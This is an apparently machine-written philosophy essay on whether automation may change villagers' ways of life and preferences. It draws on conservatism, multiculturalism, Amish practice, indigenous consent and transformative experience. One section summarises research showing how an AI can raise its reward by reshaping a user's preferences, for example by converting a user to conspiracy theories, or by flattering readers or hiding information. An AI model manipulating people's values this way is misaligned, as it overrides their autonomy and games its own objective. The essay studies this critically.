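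A way of life can contain many things like the statue. Suppose the villagers have organised the same harvest festival for 200 years, and a program could plan a better one. They may value the festival as the particular thing it is, or because their grandparents danced at it. Cohen also suggested that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, describes it as an extra amount of value that a replacement must provide. If the old festival is worth 100 and the bias is worth 20, the villagers should replace the festival only with something worth more than 120. Cohen admitted that this means giving up some improvements, since "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

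Bader shows that the bias can have strange results. Suppose the program offers two new festivals, worth 115 and 125. The villagers should refuse the first and accept the second. But if they choose the first by mistake, it becomes the existing festival and the bias then favors it. The second is now an improvement of only 10, so they should keep the first. Similarly, a generation after a village had automated its office, it would have a reason of Cohen's kind to keep the machines.

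Nebel points out that the principle also gives no reason to restore what people have lost. He imagines All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, becoming a Christian rock label. If the label has some value, Cohen's principle supports keeping it and gives no reason to bring back the college. So the principle is more useful to villagers who are about to give something up than to those who already regret doing so.

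Other philosophers explain the same intuition without a special bias. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, notes that people become attached to things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. That pain is a loss of welfare, so the council can count it among the harms of closing the office. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who judges actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. A 200-year-old festival would then be worth more than an otherwise identical new one. Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel discusses, thinks that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value, so on his view a villager who never cared for the festival has no such reason to save it.

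Cohen's own version is harder to reduce to welfare, but it is also hard to apply. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes an early draft in which Cohen declined to say how much weight the conservative truth should have in practice when it conflicts with other truths. Without knowing roughly how much, the village can't tell whether the principle justifies spending 400 units on an office that saves its users from losing 300. The principle is a better argument for keeping a festival than for keeping a clinic that misses more cancers than a program would.

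### Culture as a setting for choice

Liberals often hesitate to protect a culture for its own sake, because they care about the people who live in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that those people need a culture in order to choose, because autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and a culture both supplies the options and gives them meaning.

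Consider a girl who wants to be a sheep farmer like her aunt. She needs land and sheep, but also shearers, a market, and neighbours who can recognise a good flock. If automated farms produce all the meat and wool, she can still buy 50 sheep, but people will treat it as a hobby. A program that offers her 5,000 other careers gives her many more options but doesn't restore the one she wanted.

Jeremy Waldron, another philosopher, replied that people need cultural materials but not the whole of one culture. Americans draw on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, which never belonged to a single culture. He also warned that protecting a supposedly pure version of a culture may stop it from adapting. Kymlicka answered that borrowed ideas become real options only when they enter a people's shared language and practices. He wanted to let members keep their practices for as long as they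 wished, without preventing change.

This leaves open what deserves protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* describes one view on which a culture is a group of people formed by the same institutions, such as schools and media, so it matters that members control those institutions. If a foreign company's program teaches the village's children, the villagers lose some of that control, even if the program teaches all the local songs. On another view, members make their culture by continually arguing about it, so the places where they argue need protection more than any particular custom. A village changes its own way of life if it debates its office for a year and then closes it, but not if the villagers learn of the closure from a notice on the door.

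Governments that tried to erase indigenous cultures caused severe social dislocation and alienation, according to the entry. This is strong evidence that people can suffer when they lose their culture, but weaker evidence about automation, because those governments used force, while most people who adopt a convenient service do so willingly.

Kymlicka also thought it fair for the majority to share the burden of keeping a minority culture going, because people don't choose to be born into one. Brian Barry disagreed. He thought members of a minority should bear the burdens of their own beliefs and practices, as everyone else does, though he made an exception for disabilities, which limit what people are able to do.

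In the village, Barry's view would make the adopters pay for households that can't use the automated service, perhaps because someone is blind, but not for those that just prefer the clerk. The distinction may make little practical difference. If 12 of the 20 households can't use the service, the village has to keep the office open for them, and the other eight can use the office too at almost no extra cost. Kymlicka's argument doesn't clearly help those eight either, because he reserved the strongest rights for indigenous peoples and national minorities, and a few households that prefer a human clerk are not a culture.

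### People who want to get out

Some people may be desperate to leave a way of life that others would pay to keep. Suppose a woman's violent husband is a cousin of the clerk in the village office. She can't apply for benefits of her own without her husband hearing about it, but the automated service would let her apply in private. If women did all the cooking in the town, the end of home-cooked dinners would mean the town lost some of its traditions, but those women would gain two free hours a day. Counting by household hides these differences, because a husband may lose 15 units while his wife gains 40.

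In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher Susan Moller Okin described a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultural groups. If outsiders protect a group, they may also strengthen its more powerful members against the rest. Kymlicka's answer was to support external protections, which shield a group from the wider society, and reject internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do. On this view, the village could ask the regional government to help fund its office but could not forbid the wife to use the automated service.

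The two are not always easy to separate. If the village persuades the government not to offer the service, this looks like protection from outside, but the wife still can't use it. On the other hand, many women value a culture that treats them unfairly and want to reform it from within. An outsider who automates the office to free them may close the place where they were starting to get their way.

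The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do in areas of life that are properly their own. Some of the 20 households' loss may come from such preferences. Suppose 10 of the 15 units each household would lose come from having no clerk, and 5 from disapproving of how their neighbours now live. If all effects count, the office is worth keeping at any cost up to 300 units. If the disapproval doesn't count, the limit falls to 200. So if keeping the office costs 250, the council has to decide whether disapproval is a loss it should spend money to prevent.

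Carlsmith also imagines a group of law-abiding people whose great passion is making paperclips. They trade fairly, become richer than everyone else and eventually control most of the world's resources, while other people keep large and secure homes. He thinks turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he regards it as very different from an invasion and thinks it doesn't justify the same kind of resistance. Adopters in the village may likewise spoil something for the other 20 without wronging them. The 20 can reasonably ask for a room with a clerk in it, but they can't require their neighbours to come in and chat.

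### Better rules or constant help

It may matter how a machine improves people's lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that very powerful help could harm people by breaking the connection between their choices and what happens to them, or by seeming so reliable that they stopped making an effort.

In his example, an AI acts to ensure that a man gets at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will make $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. He seems to have earned 99.975% of the money, but his work made no difference to the total, because if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the full $1,000,000. Suppose instead that the AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does, and he earns another $999,750. He has received far more help, but each dollar he earned made him a dollar richer.

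Two ways of supporting the village's households show the same difference. One tops up every income to $30,000, and the other gives everyone $10,000. A carpenter who earns $20,000 ends up with $30,000 either way. If she takes on extra work and earns another $5,000, she gains nothing under the first scheme and $5,000 under the second. If she falls ill and earns nothing, the first scheme leaves her with $30,000 and the second with only $10,000. Keeping the connection between choices and results can therefore be hard on people who have few good choices.

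Yudkowsky tentatively proposed giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan their own lives around. He compared such rules to gravity. People learn how gravity works and build aircraft, but they don't pray to it for an exception. Courts that follow precedent are similarly predictable, so people can sign a contract knowing how a judge will read it. One reader objected that rules good enough to improve human life might be so complicated that they would amount to another mind running the world. Yudkowsky thought modern legal systems already had too many rules for anyone to know.

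This solution protects a person's power to direct her own life better than it protects her way of life. Suppose a machine makes electricity and transport almost free for everyone. The machine doesn't steer any household, but cheap deliveries may still put the village market out of business, and a farmer who loved the market can't opt out of the new conditions. So a change in general conditions also needs some kind of agreement, perhaps even more than a service that people can refuse does.

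### Futures that almost everyone prefers

People would agree more easily if almost all of them gained a great deal. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) proposed aiming for "Pareto-preferred" futures, which more or less everyone would strongly prefer. Drexler argued that AI could expand productive capacity so much that people would have little reason to fight over shares.

Suppose two countries each start with half of the world's resources. Drexler assumes, for illustration, that equal proportional increases are equally valuable. In the table, a tenfold increase counts as a gain of 1.

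| Growth in total resources | A country's final share | Its resources compared with before | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10% | 0.3 times | −0.52 |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 1.5 times | 0.18 |
| 1.5 times | 90% | 2.7 times | 0.43 |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 200 times | 2.30 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 1,000 times | 3.00 |
| 1,000 times | 90% | 1,800 times | 3.26 |

If resources grow by half, a country that takes 90% of the total instead of half more than doubles its gain, but leaves the other country much worse off than before. If resources grow a thousandfold, taking 90% adds only 0.26 to a gain of 3, and the other country still becomes 200 times richer. Trying to take 90% would then risk a war for a small improvement, so Drexler thought a country should settle for a division that others find reasonably fair.

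In his talk, Drexler said the richest people could stay on top and build starships while the poorest had only orbital spacecraft. This would preserve relative wealth, but it wouldn't give everyone what they want. Even with a thousand times more wealth, only one family can live in the best house in the village. A baker may be much richer and still miss being the person whose bread everyone wanted, now that a machine bakes better. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, accepts that concern for relative status can limit agreement and that the desire for power over others is a bigger problem. It adds that a vast increase in wealth can still give everyone a high standard of living, even with large inequalities.

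Envy is a problem for the Pareto test, which approves a change only if it leaves everyone at least as well off. If a man's envy of his neighbour's new house counts as a loss, almost no change passes, but if it doesn't count, someone has to decide which unhappiness matters. Shared spaces are a better reason to doubt that a change leaves everyone at least as well off, because the people who object need not be envious. A woman who values a silent valley can't have silence while drones deliver her neighbours' shopping, however much she earns.

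Such losses make harmless changes rare in large groups. Suppose each person has a 99% chance of losing nothing from a change, independently of everyone else. In a village of 100 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody loses. In a town of 1,000, the chance is about one in 23,000. Drexler's phrase "more or less everyone" avoids this problem, but it allows a future in which the few who lose are always the same people.

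His article also sets aside the deep disruption he expects from any very powerful technology. He argues that resource growth still affects people's incentives, whether or not the resulting future is better than the present. That is reasonable in an argument about preventing conflict. But the widower in the village objects precisely to the disruption of ordinary life, so a 200-fold increase in his income doesn't show that he would prefer the change.

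### Consent by a whole people

International law already addresses who must agree before others change some groups' way of life. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls for "free, prior and informed consent", meaning consent that a people gives without pressure, before the decision, and knowing what it involves. The people gives this consent as a group, so one member's objection isn't necessarily enough to withhold it.

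The Declaration's wording varies with the kind of decision. Article 10 says that no relocation may take place without consent, and Article 29 says the same about storing hazardous materials on indigenous land. Article 19 requires states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 uses similar words about projects such as mines and dams.

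Governments and indigenous peoples disagree about whether the second kind of wording creates a veto. The United States said in 2010 that it understood the Declaration to call for meaningful consultation, but not necessarily agreement. Many indigenous organisations reply that people who can't say no have not consented. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, took a position between the two in 2009. He denied that Article 19 creates a general veto, but held that there is a presumption against going ahead without a people's consent when a measure would significantly and directly affect their life or territory.

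Suppose a government wants to replace the nurses at an indigenous community's clinic with a diagnostic program. This is an administrative measure, so Article 19 would require the government to consult the community through the community's own representative institutions before adopting the program. If the community refused, the government could still go ahead under the American reading, provided it had sincerely tried to persuade the community. On Anaya's reading, whether it could go ahead would depend on how much the clinic matters to the community's life. This seems sensible, because a group should have more power to block the loss of its only nurses than a change in how the clinic orders bandages. But someone has to judge the impact, and a government that does so itself has an obvious interest in finding that the impact is small.

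Consulting people too late can make their rights much less useful. In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that licences for wind turbines on the Fosen peninsula were invalid because the turbines interfered with the right of Sámi reindeer herders to enjoy their culture. The company had already built the turbines, which kept running after the ruling. The herders later reached settlements, but they never got the chance to bargain before construction.

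The Declaration is not a treaty, and Article 46 permits some limits on its rights, including limits strictly necessary to protect the rights of others. The Declaration also protects the 20 households in the village only if they are an indigenous people.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of several hundred thousand people, mostly in the United States, decide together which technology to use. They live in church districts of a few dozen families, and each district follows its own rules, most of them unwritten. Twice a year, before communion, baptised members meet to affirm the rules. If they disagree seriously, the district may postpone communion until they settle the matter.

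The Amish usually ask what a device would do to family and community, not whether the device itself is evil. Many districts forbid members to own cars, which would make it easy for families to live far apart, but let them ride in cars that other people drive. Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes in about 1910 but later accepted shared ones in small sheds outside. A farmer can call a vet from the shed, but a ringing phone doesn't interrupt dinner, and a neighbour who wants to chat still has a reason to visit.

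The village council considered only whether to keep its office or close it. An Amish district might have allowed the automated service but put it on one shared computer in the office. Households would save time on their forms and still meet each other. The writer Kevin Kelly has described another Amish practice, in which a member tries a new device with the bishop's provisional approval and must give it up if it harms the community. This lets the district learn from one household, and reverse its decision if necessary, before everyone depends on the device.

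Amish rules about technology work partly because the Amish share a religion and expect obedience. The Amish also rely on outsiders for hospitals, paid drivers and customers. A secular town would find it much harder to persuade 10,000 people to put their computers in a shed, and it couldn't enforce the rule by threatening to expel people from a church.

### Who speaks, and who can leave

A group can consent only through particular people, and its members may disagree about who those people are. All 20 elected First Nations councils along the route of the Coastal GasLink pipeline in western Canada signed agreements with the company. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, one of the peoples on the route, opposed the pipeline. The elected councils derive their powers from Canadian law and mainly govern reserves, while the hereditary chiefs claim authority over the wider traditional territory.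 A company that only needs a signature has a reason to look for whichever leaders will sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on multiculturalism warns that leaders may also exaggerate how united their group is to strengthen its case.

The Declaration lets indigenous peoples choose representatives by their own procedures, but it also guarantees its rights equally to men and women. An outsider who wants a group's agreement to automation could therefore ask how the group reached its decision and whether women and young people took part. Insisting on a particular kind of vote would be harder to justify, since that would itself change how the group lives.

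Those who lose an argument within a group need some protection too. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the state should leave groups alone, as long as people are free to leave them. Amish practice shows the appeal and the limits of this idea. People who grow up Amish choose as young adults whether to be baptised, and most do. Those who decide against it can usually stay in touch with their families. But someone who breaks the rules or leaves after baptism may be shunned, which can mean that her parents won't eat at the same table with her.

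Children are in a weaker position. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court gave Amish communities the right to take their children out of school at about 14. The Amish had argued that children who stayed until 16 were more likely to leave the community. The schools may have been drawing children away from a life they would have enjoyed, but they may also have been giving them the knowledge they needed to consider another one. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because he thought the courts should hear what the children themselves wanted. A community could partly answer his objection by letting any child who wished to stay in school do so.

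The freedom to leave also helps people less if they have nowhere to go. A young woman who leaves an Amish district can find work in a nearby city, where most people already live as she wants to. Someone who dislikes an automated village can move to one that still has a clerk, but only until the last village closes its office. After that, the people who want the old life would have to find one another and rebuild it together.

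## What if the change alters what people want?

A villager who fought to save the office may be glad, ten years later, that she lost. The welfare and consent criteria are both hard to apply to a change that also alters what she wants.

### Two sets of preferences

Suppose a farmer is thinking of letting machines run her farm. She rates her present life 8 out of 10 and life with the machines 5. If she goes ahead, she will gradually come to care about other things, and will then rate her old life 2 and the new one 9.

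| When she gives the rating | Old life | New life | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| After the change | 2 | 9 | +7 |

The change is a loss of 3 by her earlier preferences and a gain of 7 by her later ones. We could also compare how she will rate her life if she stays (8) and how she will eventually rate it if she changes (9), which makes the change a gain of 1.

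Asking for her consent doesn't settle the matter either, because she would refuse the machines today but would refuse to give them up a few years after getting them. A rule against changing her life without her consent would therefore protect whichever life she already had.

A hedonist can avoid part of the problem by asking how pleasant each life would be for the person living it, whatever she would think of the other life. A desire theorist still has to decide which of her preferences count.

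Some changes in preference are easier to deal with because they are temporary. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes wanting at 1 pm to spend five minutes on social media, wanting thirty minutes once he has logged on, and wishing at 1:31 that he had stopped after five. His original preference comes back, so we naturally side with it. We can't dismiss the farmer's later preferences as a moment of temptation, because her original preference doesn't return.

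### Choosing what you can't imagine

The farmer's 5 may be little more than a guess. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes their core preferences. Her standard example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also imagines an invitation to become a vampire. You could learn everything that humans know about vampires and still not know what it would be like to be one.

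According to decision theory, people should weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. If Paul is right, the farmer can't do this, because she doesn't know what value to give the new life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. The farmer could get similar evidence by spending a month with a cousin who has automated his farm. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look, because you can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

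Paul answers that people who choose a life in this way rely on values that others have assigned to it, so the choice isn't authentically theirs. The philosopher Sarah Moss has pointed out another problem with relying on other people's reports. Suppose 90 out of 100 farmers who automated are glad they did, but only three of the ten who most enjoyed working with animals are. If our farmer is like those ten, her chance of being glad is closer to 30% than to 90%, and she may not know which trait matters.

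Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. This could be a good reason for the farmer to try the machines, but it is a poor reason for a council to automate a whole village, because most residents may not be curious. Curiosity also doesn't help the farmer decide when both options would change her. If the local market is about to close, she will find out what a new life is like whatever she decides.

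Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes people who work towards a value they only partly understand, such as someone who studies wine to learn to appreciate it. A farmer who automated so that she could learn to paint might be doing this, and her later love of painting would then be something she had aimed at. If instead she came to like the options she had left after her neighbours bought machines and hand-worked farms became unprofitable, she would not have aimed at that change in what she wanted.

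### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a later book, treats a person as a series of selves who make decisions on behalf of the whole group. On this view, the value of an option is a weighted average of the values the selves assign to it. In a 2021 Open for Debate piece of the same title, he explains that future selves deserve some weight because they must live with the decision, and that past selves may deserve some too if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

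A future self counts only towards the option that would bring it into existence. Suppose the farmer gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w. If she stays, her preferences don't change, so both selves rate her life 8. If she automates, her present self rates the new life 5 and her future self rates it 9, so the average is

5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w.

This is more than 8 only if w is below 25%. If she averaged the loss of 3 and the gain of 7, she would automate whenever w was below 70%. But that calculation includes a future self's low opinion of the old life, and that self will never exist if she stays.

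Counting past selves can change the answer. With weights of 20% for the present self and 80% for the future self, automating wins by 8.2 to 8. Suppose that at 20 she went deeply into debt to buy the farm, and would have rated the old life 10 and the new one 2. If her 20-year-old self gets 10% of the weight and the future self's share falls to 70%, staying wins by 8.2 to 7.5.

Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get, so the farmer still has to decide what she owes them. Paul objects that his method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The method also requires all the selves to use the same scale. In his draft, Pettigrew compares this kind of rating to temperature, where the numbers depend on whether you use Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the future farmer's scores are higher only because she marks more generously, and her 9 equals the present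 farmer's 7, then the new life can't average more than 7, and she should stay, whatever the weights are.

Who sets the weights also matters. A firm that sells farm machinery would want w close to zero, and could then describe any sale as a service to the customer's future self.

### Sour grapes

The farmer's rating of her old life might fall from 8 to 2 because she can no longer have it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to poor options.

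Suppose the shearers retire and the market closes after she automates. She may think less of her old life because it would hurt to go on wanting it. We could test this by offering to restore that life, including the shearers and the market. If her rating of her old life then rose from 2 to 7, her gain from the change would fall from 7 to 2.

Her earlier ratings may be adaptive as well. If she has never had a week off, the 8 might only reflect how well she has learned to live without one. Amartya Sen discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which almost half of the widowers but very few of the widows said their health was poor or indifferent. He thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier. A council that asked only whether people were satisfied could miss the same kind of deprivation, in an old way of life or a new one.

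But dismissing what people say about their own lives is risky. People with disabilities often rate their lives much higher than others expect, and the others may be wrong about what those lives are like. To show that a preference is adaptive, we need evidence besides the preference itself, such as what options the person had when she formed it and whether it changes when her options improve.

### An AI that can change its own marks

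In machine learning, a reward function is a rule for scoring what a system does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Most methods for getting AI to follow people's wishes assume that this rule stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a affects both the state of the world, s, and the person. The probability of each combination of new states is

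T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and the reward, R_θ, depends on θ. The AI can therefore raise its score in two ways, by doing what the person wants or by changing what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he scores it −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later time +100. If the AI never shows him any, the score is 0. If it keeps showing them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

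To apply the model to the farmer, suppose her AI assistant is planning for the next ten years and her preferences would change after one year with the machines. The table compares four of the paper's definitions of what the assistant should aim for.

| Definition | Preferences that score each year | Old life | New life | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in that year | 80 | 5 + 9 × 9 = 86 | Change her life |
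| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 80 | 90 | Change her life |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 80 | 50 | Leave it alone |
| Unambiguous desirability | Earlier and later ones, separately | 80 and 20 | 50 and 90 | Leave it alone |

Real-time reward counts each year as it feels to the person living it, which seems sensible, but it is also the definition under which the AI converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues think systems that recommend videos or posts come close to using it when they learn to maximise clicks over time. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over n years, the farmer's new life scores 9n − 4 and her old one 8n, so the assistant would leave her alone if it planned for three years and change her life if it planned for five. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one permanent change of preferences. If the person's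 average score after the change would be higher than the best she could average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

A very short planning period isn't safe either. In another of their examples, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less. An AI that considers only the next click will keep showing such headlines, while one that plans further ahead will stop.

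Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to influence people, since their original objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare it to a standard way of training chatbots, in which people read finished answers and say which they prefer. A chatbot can do well in this training by flattering the reader or hiding information.

Initial reward protects the farmer from the assistant, but it can also trap people in their old preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient approved of on his first day might go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts after he had started to question them. Initial reward also doesn't prevent all harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there,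 however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues also consider using the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. This allows for natural growth but not for improving on it, and it still makes the poet miserable. A stricter version forbids the AI to alter the course of a person's preferences at all. That would rule out a lot of teaching and therapy, whose purpose is often to change people.

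Their own proposal starts from unambiguous desirability, which lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. This is like a Pareto improvement among a person's possible selves. It protects Bob, but if a single possible self objects, as the present farmer does, the AI might do nothing.

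The proposal also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. If the farmer's assistant does nothing while her neighbours automate and the market closes, her life and preferences will change anyway. An assistant that helped her adjust might then fail the test because the result would be compared with a life she could no longer have.

We can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable. If we keep all the numbers but replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a boy hates at first and would later love, the influence seems much less sinister. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between excessive caution and difficult judgements about which influence is legitimate. Their examples are very simple, and the AI in them knows exactly how people's preferences will change. More realistic cases would probably be harder, since the AI would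 also have to work out how they will change.

Later work has mostly taken up the question of why preferences change. The answer affects which preferences an AI should follow.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences can change over time. An AI should probably follow someone's later answers if they differ because she has thought harder about what she values, but keep to her earlier ones if she has stopped reading the questions carefully.

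*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants have the same problem as systems with one fixed set of values, because they aim for what a user seems to want now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. The farmer's 9, for example, would be the same whether she had discovered painting or the assistant had worn her down.

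### Do language models change people's values?

The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found consistent political, cultural and moral leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models changed people's stated positions at least as effectively as human persuaders. They also cite research showing that words typical of language models have spread into academic writing and podcasts. Because people can adopt new words without changing their values, this research shows only that the models influence how people express themselves.

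There is better evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe controlled studies in which AI help could improve one person's writing or ideas while reducing variety across the group. But these studies measured stories and ideas, and people who write similar stories may still want very different lives.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are most concerned about a feedback loop in which models learn from what people write and do, people change in response to the models, and later models learn from the changed people. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 prefer to save their money and 40 prefer to spend it. A model learns the majority view and recommends saving to everyone. If a tenth of the remaining spenders change their minds each year, about 14 are left after ten years. A new model would then learn from a town where 86% prefer saving, and might recommend it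 more confidently.

Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't fix this, because all 86 savers sincerely hold the view they express. The loop therefore differs from model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from text that other models wrote. Because of the loop, the 86% isn't independent evidence that the model gave good advice.

Nobody has shown that the whole loop operates in practice, and the rate of a tenth a year is invented. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that almost no studies examine how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to think for themselves. They expect opinions to converge most where a few similar models dominate and people have little access to other advice. Varied or personalised models could weaken the effect, and AI could even increase diversity by showing people options they would never otherwise have heard of. The effects of a single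 persuasive conversation can fade within months, but we can't infer from that how consulting the same assistant every day for ten years would affect someone. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's values before they start using an assistant, then follow them at different levels of use, preferably assigned at random.

### Asking before and after

One practical test is whether the person endorses the change, but this is too weak if they are asked only afterwards. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns of the methods, he is glad they were used. The government would pass a test proposed by the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, that people are better off "as judged by themselves", but it has not respected the man's autonomy.

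His gladness would be better evidence if he would have regretted staying childless. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people may be happy with a life-changing choice either way, in which case the test doesn't favor either option. The farmer, for example, would be content with her life whether she automated or not. One of the people in Pettigrew's draft would regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

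Requiring endorsement both before and after the change is safer. It blocks the adoption scheme and stops the assistant from automating the farm, because the farmer objects now. But it would also stop anyone else from pushing her towards a change she would be grateful for all her life. That loss seems acceptable when a company or a government wants to change a competent adult, since she can still decide to take the risk herself.

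The test becomes less useful over a generation. The farmer's daughter may grow up with the machines and rate the old life 2 and the new one 9 without ever having changed her mind. Once everyone who remembers the old life has died, a survey may find almost unanimous support for the new one, but it might have found the same support for the old life if nothing had changed.

### Judging how the change happens

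A second test is whether the person would accept the process that changes her preferences if she understood it. The farmer might be happy for her assistant to arrange a month on an automated farm and introduce her to people who regretted automating as well as people who didn't. She probably wouldn't agree to let it hide the people with regrets, or make manual work more tiring so that she would give up, even though she might end up at the same 9.

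A change can pass this test even if the farmer can't yet evaluate it. She only has to know whether she is willing to let this kind of experience change her mind, not whether she will like the new life. The test also explains why it is acceptable for a good teacher, but not a cult, to change someone's tastes.

But the process may also change her view of it. The man who adopted a child ended up approving of emotional blackmail. So the process has to be judged by her beforehand or by people it hasn't affected. For that, developers have to disclose what their systems are optimized for and how they influence people, which the developers themselves may not know. If an assistant has learned from millions of conversations that reassurance keeps people subscribed, it may discourage second thoughts even though nobody designed it to.

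### Keeping the old life available

A third test is whether people can go back. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested making big decisions more gradual and easier to reverse, for instance by living with someone before marrying them. The farmer could automate one field and keep her sheep for two years. If she turned out like the poet and hated her new life, she could return to her old one.

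Being able to go back protects the farmer less if her preferences change as predicted. The benefits office could use its trial to find out whether a program was bad, since it judged the program by the same standard throughout. The farmer's standard changes, so if she rates the old life 2 after two years, she won't go back, and staying won't show that her earlier self was wrong.

Small steps can also take people further than they meant to go. At each stage, the farmer's preferences at the time might slightly favor more automation, until she ends up in the life she originally rated 5. It could help if she wrote down beforehand what she values about farming and what would make her want to stop automating, then reread it before each step. She might no longer agree with it, but she would know that she had changed her mind.

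The old life may be more useful to her daughter, who doesn't yet prefer either the old life or the new one. If a few farms nearby still work by hand, she can spend a summer on one before deciding how she wants to live.
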